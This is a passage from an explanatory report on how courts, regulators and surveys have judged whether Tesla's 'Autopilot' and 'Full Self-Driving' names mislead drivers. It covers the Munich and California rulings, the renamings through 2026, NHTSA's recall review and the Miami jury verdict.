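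The 98 percent figure from Tesla's survey is probably right, but it is less reassuring than it looks, because an owner can know that the driver is responsible and still think the car will stop for a truck. In the AAA Foundation experiment, 88 of 90 people, also 98 percent, understood the driver's role after training, but those in the AutonoDrive group still overestimated what the car could do and kept their hands off the wheel for longer. Tesla's survey mainly measured whether owners knew they were responsible, while NHTSA was mostly concerned about drivers overestimating the car.

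The survey has other weaknesses. Tesla paid for it while a government was pressing the company to drop the name, and owners can easily guess the right answer when asked whether drivers must stay in control. It also reached only people who had bought the car and seen its warnings. But owners are the people who use Autopilot, while most of the drivers in the IIHS survey had never used anything like it. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because the name can mislead many people while most owners learn that they must stay in control before they use the system much, though some may not.

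The argument from aviation is hard to test because participants in these studies were not asked what they thought an aircraft autopilot does. Part of the IIHS result is compatible with Tesla's reading. A pilot can let go of the controls while the autopilot flies and still be in charge of the aircraft, so a person who understood the word as pilots do might well say that taking hands off the wheel was safe. The answers about reading, texting and sleeping are harder to explain this way, since a driver doing any of these is not supervising the car. They suggest that at least some people understand "Autopilot" much as Hart feared.

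### A misleading name or a car that usually works

*Habits attitudes and expectations of regular users of partial driving* reports a survey of regular users of three systems. Among Super Cruise users, 53 percent said they were comfortable treating the system as self-driving, compared with 42 percent of Autopilot users and 12 percent of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. If names were the main cause of overreliance, regular Autopilot users should trust their system more than people who use systems with milder names.

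This nearly reverses the order that the IIHS found in the public, where Autopilot was the most misleading of five names and only 27 percent thought Super Cruise safe to use without hands. The questions were different, so the comparison is rough. But Super Cruise users, who can drive hands-free, trusted their system most, although the public inferred less from its name than from Autopilot's. ProPILOT Assist users trusted theirs least, although its name contains the word "pilot". The paper attributes users' perceptions and behaviour partly to system design, which fits the figures better than the names do. It also warns that the three systems have different kinds of owners, so some of the gap may come from who buys a Cadillac, a Tesla or a Nissan.

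Tesla's name "Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta" implied far more automation than its name "Autopilot". But *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, based on interviews with FSD Beta users, found evidence of complacency with Autopilot and not with FSD Beta. Users described growing complacent with Autopilot over time, working on a laptop or, in one case, going 44 miles without looking up. A likely reason is that FSD Beta still made mistakes often enough to keep them watching, while Autopilot seldom did on freeways.

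Interviews with people who signed up to test unfinished software are the best evidence that a bold name is not enough to make drivers complacent. But these people are unusual, and their answers depend on what they remember and are willing to admit. The interviews also don't rule out that the name has some influence alongside the car's reliability.

IIHS researchers have also written that attention tends to wane as drivers spend more time using partial automation, and they do not limit this to Autopilot. However, an on-road study by Stapel and colleagues, cited in the FSD Beta paper, found no substantial difference in attention between manual and partially automated driving.

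Drivers also link their confidence to how the car performs. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports interviews with a small group of operators, many of whom said they grew comfortable with the system through repeated use and its consistent behaviour. One said that it "drives better than a human". Another felt that the system had saved them when the car "swerved right out of the way" of a vehicle that had run a red light. A month before he died, Joshua Brown had posted a very similar story about a truck on an interstate.

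## Regulators and courts on the name, and what Tesla changed, 2020–2026

NHTSA had left the name "Autopilot" out of the recall, but other bodies had more direct power over how Tesla marketed its cars. German courts could forbid an advertisement, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could suspend the company's licences to build and sell cars. The German attempt to ban the name failed on appeal. The California case ended in February 2026 with Tesla dropping the name from its marketing in the state. Shortly before that, Tesla had stopped fitting basic Autopilot to new cars.

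### Munich: a ban that did not last

In 2016 the German government asked Tesla to drop the name "Autopilot", and the vehicle regulator also sent the request in a letter, according to DW's *Germany to Tesla* (2016). Tesla kept advertising "Autopilot" in Germany. In 2019 the Wettbewerbszentrale, an industry-funded association that takes action against unfair competition, sued over the web page where German customers ordered a Model 3. The page listed "Autopilot" as included and "full potential for autonomous driving" as an option.

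The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) ruled for the association on 14 July 2020. Its judgment, *Irreführende Werbeaussagen über Fahrassistenzsysteme eines Pkw* (2020), forbade Tesla to advertise with either phrase in the way it had on that page, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Under German law the association had to show only a sufficient danger that people would be misled, not that anyone actually had been.

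The judges asked what an average consumer would understand by "Autopilot", allowing for the extra care people take over an expensive purchase. They reasoned that the word joins "auto", for automatic, to "pilot", and so suggests a vehicle that a computer controls without any manual steering. They thought it would also remind people of aircraft, where people believe the autopilot takes complete control for parts of the flight. Tesla had submitted a Wikipedia extract to support its own reading, and the judges quoted its statement that the pilot is free to concentrate on other tasks.

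Tesla had defended the name in 2016 by comparison with aviation, but in Munich it argued that car buyers do not think of aviation when they read "Autopilot" and take it as a general word for driver assistance. The judges said they had never come across that usage.

Tesla also submitted a survey in which, by its account, 98 percent of participants did not associate the name with a fully autonomous car. The court gave the survey no weight because only Tesla drivers had taken part. If it was the 2016 puls Marktforschung survey, Tesla also described it inaccurately, since the 98 percent figure came from a different question, about the driver's duty to keep control. Without better evidence, the judges relied on their own understanding of the word, as potential customers, to decide how the public understands it.

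The last argument concerned a small-print note on the order page. According to the note, the functions then active required driver supervision and did not allow autonomous operation. But it also mentioned "autonomy functions" that would need billions of kilometres of evidence and legal approval, and the judges thought a buyer could not tell which functions were which. They disregarded the warnings in the manual, on the car's screen and at the handover because customers see most of these only after buying the car.

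The Munich Higher Regional Court then overturned the ban on the name. Basic Thinking (2022), a German technology site, reports that the appeal judges thought Tesla's intended audience understood that its cars "can neither drive autonomously nor are allowed to" in Germany (translated). The judges agreed with the association on some other phrases, but Tesla had already removed these from its website. On 28 July 2022, the Federal Court of Justice rejected the association's attempt to appeal. According to Silicon UK's *Tesla Allowed To Continue Autonomous Driving Advertising In Germany*, this left Tesla free to advertise "Autopilot inclusive" and "full potential for autonomous driving".

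Nobody in the case disputed that Autopilot was a Level 2 system. The two courts disagreed about how much readers learn from the text around a name, and a survey of ordinary car buyers would have helped answer that question. Both courts also asked whether people would think the car could drive itself completely. Joshua Brown had told his viewers that it could not, so he would not have counted as misled under that test.

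### The California case

On the day the German case ended, the California DMV filed two accusations (formal charges against a licence holder) with the state's Office of Administrative Hearings, one concerning Tesla's licence to manufacture cars and the other its licence to sell them. The DMV objected to "Autopilot", to "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a sentence on Tesla's website saying the system was designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV now dates the accusations to November 2023, perhaps because it filed a revised version.

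Tesla first argued that the DMV had waited too long. In a filing described in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023), it said the DMV had known about the two names since Tesla began using them, in 2014 and 2016, and that the case violated Tesla's right to free speech. The argument about delay failed, as a similar one had in Munich.

At a hearing on 7 June 2024, Tesla asked for the case to be dismissed. Its lawyers said that it had disclosed many times that drivers must supervise the features, and that "capability" referred to what the cars would do after future software updates. Administrative Law Judge Juliet Cox refused, siding with the DMV's lawyer, who wanted a chance to present evidence first, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). The evidence hearing ran from 21 to 25 July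 2025, and the proposed decision followed on 20 November.

In the ruling quoted by Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, the judge found that Tesla had deliberately used the ambiguity of the name "Autopilot", in "a long but unlawful tradition" of misleading consumers while being able to deny the intended meaning. She did not find the name "unambiguously false", but said a reasonable person could wrongly believe that a car on Autopilot does not need the driver's constant, undivided attention.

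The California test is much easier to fail than the Munich one. Someone may know that a Tesla is not autonomous, as the Culver City driver did, and still think it safe to look away for ten seconds. The test is therefore closer to what the NTSB means by overreliance, and it makes Tesla's 98 percent figure largely irrelevant.

The judge was harsher about "Full Self-Driving", which she called "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the phrase literally, which is an awkward defence for a product name. She also rejected the claim that the website described future abilities, because Tesla had written it in the present tense.

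Unlike the Munich judges, she had surveys of people who had seen Tesla's marketing to consider. But *Tesla engaged in deceptive marketing for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, judge rules* quotes her as writing that the DMV's authority over advertising "does not depend on evidence" that a particular advertisement actually deceived or harmed someone. Tesla replied publicly that "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem". Even if this is true, the DMV did not need a customer complaint to prove its case. The lack of complaints is also weak evidence that nobody was misled, because a driver with a false idea of a car has no reason to complain until something exposes the mistake.

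The DMV had also alleged that customers' overconfidence had contributed to dozens of crashes and several deaths. The judge read the law as allowing her to find the advertising unlawful without deciding whether that was true. She refused to order restitution because the case had not established any measurable financial loss to customers.

### The penalty

The judge proposed suspending both licences for 30 days. Tesla called this "draconian", but she wrote that without a suspension the DMV had no reason to expect Tesla to change the name. By law the proposal went back to the DMV, which had brought the case and had the final say.

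The department adopted the findings on 16 December 2025 but reduced the penalty. According to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), it permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence, so the Fremont factory did not have to close. It gave Tesla 60 days to act on the term "Autopilot" or lose its dealer's licence for 30 days. (Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Faces California Sales Halt Over Marketing of Autopilot* (2025) gave the delay as 90 days, to allow for an appeal or compliance.) Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which the DMV accepted.

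Tesla said that sales in California would continue uninterrupted, and they did. On 17 February 2026 the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that the company had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state. The DMV imposed no suspension. Its announcement did not mention the name on the screens or in the manuals of existing owners' cars.

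### What Tesla renamed, and what it withdrew

In January 2026, Tesla removed Autosteer from all new Model 3 and Model Y cars, although the DMV's terms did not require this, according to Dagens' *Tesla drops Autopilot branding after public pressure pushes it back*. Lautier's *Tesla abandonne le nom Autopilot en Californie pour éviter une suspension* describes the change as the end of basic Autopilot on new cars in the United States and Canada. Tesla had already left Autosteer out of the Cybertruck pickup and the cheapest versions of other models.

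The timing suggests a commercial motive as well as a legal one. The DMV's deadline fell on 14 February, the day Tesla stopped selling Full Self-Driving for a one-time $8,000 and began offering it only by subscription, at $99 a month. New customers who wanted the car to steer itself now had to subscribe. Tesla lost little by giving up the name "Autopilot" once it had removed the product from its new cars, and the DMV's decision probably explains the date of the change better than the change itself.

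The change of name is a mixed result for drivers' understanding. Buyers now see "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" instead of "Autopilot", the name NHTSA criticised. The judge in California had called "Full Self-Driving" without the qualifier false, and "Autopilot" only ambiguous. The word "Supervised" does tell drivers what their job is, but the AAA Foundation's experiment suggests that a name may still influence drivers who recognise that it is misleading.

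On 6 October 2026, Germany's transport ministry published a statement calling the name "Full Self-Driving Supervised" misleading, because the driver must pay attention at all times and remains fully responsible. Three days later, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla's German website had replaced the name with "Tesla Assisted Driving". Tesla had offered the new name in September during talks with the transport minister, Steffen Bilger.

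The ministry negotiated the renaming, and it had leverage because Tesla needed approval to offer the system across the European Union. Bilger said he wanted drivers to have it as soon as possible. Moon (2026), in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is now called Assisted Driving in Europe*, also notes that the renaming came while Tesla was seeking approval in more countries. In 2016, the regulator had asked Tesla by letter to drop the name "Autopilot," without success.

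The two sides also agreed that the system could exceed the speed limit by at most 10 percent, compared with up to 50 percent in the version approved in the Netherlands. This cap may do more for safety than the name. Jeremy Banner's car was travelling about 25 percent over the limit when it hit the truck. According to Lambert, the rest of the German page barely changed. It still promised that the car would drive "almost anywhere" under supervision and ended with a section headed "The future is autonomous" (translated).

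The names stood as follows after the October change:

| Market | Old name | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Autopilot | Dropped from marketing in California; basic package no longer fitted to new cars |
| United States | Full Self-Driving Capability | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
| European Union and United Kingdom | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Tesla Assisted Driving |
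| China | Autopilot | Assisted Driving |
| China | Full Self-Driving | Intelligent Assisted Driving |

The source for the United Kingdom is TechRadar's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is dead in the UK and Europe*. The Chinese names come from *Tesla Rebranding in China* by Shop4Tesla, a seller of Tesla accessories, which attributes them to a message from Tesla to owners and to local regulations. The functions in China did not change with the names. The renaming would have made a useful natural experiment, because the same owners had the same cars under a new name, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of how people drove before and after.

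These changes mainly affect new customers. The two million American cars that Tesla recalled in December 2023 presumably still have Autosteer, so the recall's changes to that feature matter more for road safety than its current name.

### Whether the recall worked

NHTSA opened query RQ24-009 into the recall in April 2024 and wrote to Tesla on 6 May. The letter, NHTSA (2024), lists 20 crashes of cars that had the new software. In nine, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. In six, the car lost traction, and in five, the driver had accidentally cancelled Autosteer. The same three kinds of crash had led to the recall.

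The 20 crashes do not show whether the remedy worked. NHTSA had counted 216 crashes of these kinds in the year to August 2023, about 18 a month, so 20 in less than five months would be a much lower rate. But cars received the update gradually, Tesla filed many crash reports late, and the count was preliminary.

The agency's doubts about the design of the remedy are more informative:

- At its test centre, NHTSA could find no difference in when the warnings began between cars with and without the update if the cabin camera was covered. This could matter for older cars that have no such camera.
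- Tesla had added a way to switch Autopilot on with one pull of the stalk instead of two. With this setting, a driver who accidentally overrode the steering would also switch off the cruise control, and would feel the car slow down. But it was not the default on cars already on the road, and drivers could turn it off, even while driving.
- Tesla had altered the stricter checks that followed each activation of Autopilot, by changing their sensitivity and the period over which they ran.
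- Tesla had released other updates for problems that NHTSA had raised, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads, without making them part of the recall.

The remedy was also limited off the highway, where, according to the letter, the stricter checks applied as the car approached traffic controls. At the farm entrance where Banner died, the stop sign was on the truck's side, so the new checks might not have come on for him.

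NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven with and without Autopilot, month by month before the recall and week by week after it, and for the number of warnings and suspensions drivers had received. It also asked whether Tesla had tested the recall's changes on people and predicted how many crashes they would prevent. The mileage would give the agency some of the data it needs to compare crash rates before and after the recall. It is unclear whether NHTSA has reached a conclusion.

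That same month, an ODI official emailed Tesla about seven posts on its X account that he said "exhibit disengaged driver behavior" or otherwise implied that Full Self-Driving could drive by itself. He asked the company to revisit its communications. Krisher (2024), in *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive*, adds that the official also objected to a video on Tesla's website, with a caption similar to that of the video Banner's estate said had misled him.

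### The Miami verdict

Tesla settled most of the lawsuits over fatal Autopilot crashes before a jury could decide them. It settled with Walter Huang's family in April 2024, just before the trial, and later with Banner's estate. A Miami jury did hear a case over a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a 2019 Model S when he dropped his phone. He bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

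McGee survived and testified that he had believed the car would brake if something was in its way. Tesla answered that he had been speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and that no car could have prevented the crash. McGee's testimony deserves some caution because he gave it years later and had strong reason to shift some of the blame. Still, it describes the false expectation that NHTSA wrote about in 2024, and Brown and Banner may have had the same gap in knowledge. McGee's belief was about braking, though, and he could have picked it up from the name, Tesla's publicity or the car's behaviour in traffic.

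In August 2025 the jury put 33 percent of the blame on Tesla and the larger share on McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* breaks down the damages Tesla owes into $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo, and $200 million, more than four-fifths of the total, in punitive damages. The Miami case was in federal court, whereas the ruling that had kept Banner's estate from seeking punitive damages came from a state court.

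It is impossible to say how much the name contributed to the verdict. Brett Schreiber, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, told Jalopnik (*Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*) that the jury had held Tesla liable for the part played by Autopilot and by the company's "misrepresentations of its capabilities". Schreiber represented the winning side, and the verdict also rested on the system's design. The jurors had also heard Elon Musk's public statements about Autopilot, so they were judging years of publicity as well as the name.

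Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to set the verdict aside. According to Electrek (2026), it argued that carmakers do not "insure the world against harm" by reckless drivers, and it objected to the use of Musk's statements. Electrek also reports that the company had turned down a $60 million settlement. Bloom denied Tesla's request in a decision made public on 20 February 2026. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Insurance Journal (2026) expected the company to appeal.

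### Deception, liability and probable cause

The regulators and courts that have ruled on Autopilot were answering different questions, so a finding by one cannot substitute for a finding by another.

| Finding | Question | Must a driver have been misled? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive advertising (German courts, California DMV) | Is the wording likely to mislead an ordinary buyer? | No | Tesla must change the wording |
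| Liability (a civil jury) | Did the company's conduct help cause this injury, and what is its share of the fault? | Not always; a dangerous design can be enough | Damages |
| Safety defect (NHTSA) | Does the car pose an unreasonable risk? | No | Recall |
| Probable cause (NTSB) | Why did this crash happen? | No, though the board may infer it | Non-binding recommendations |

The California judge considered Tesla's advertising and what a reasonable person might take from it. A deception case doesn't require a crash, so her finding would hold even if every driver in the NTSB's investigations had understood the system. For the same reason, the finding cannot be used to explain any of those crashes. Huang's car, for example, had a system whose name the judge considered unlawfully ambiguous, but he already knew where it went wrong.

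Liability is closer to probable cause because both concern a particular event. But a jury has to divide the fault among the people and companies involved, and it can punish them. The NTSB does neither, so it can list a truck driver, a car's design and a regulator's inaction without saying how much each one mattered.

The Miami jurors also had different evidence from the NTSB investigators. They could weigh Musk's statements and hear the driver questioned, while the investigators had mostly logs and, in the fatal cases, could not question the driver, who had died. The investigators did not need to consider advertising to explain why a car had not stopped, and federal law would have kept the board's conclusions out of a damages trial anyway.
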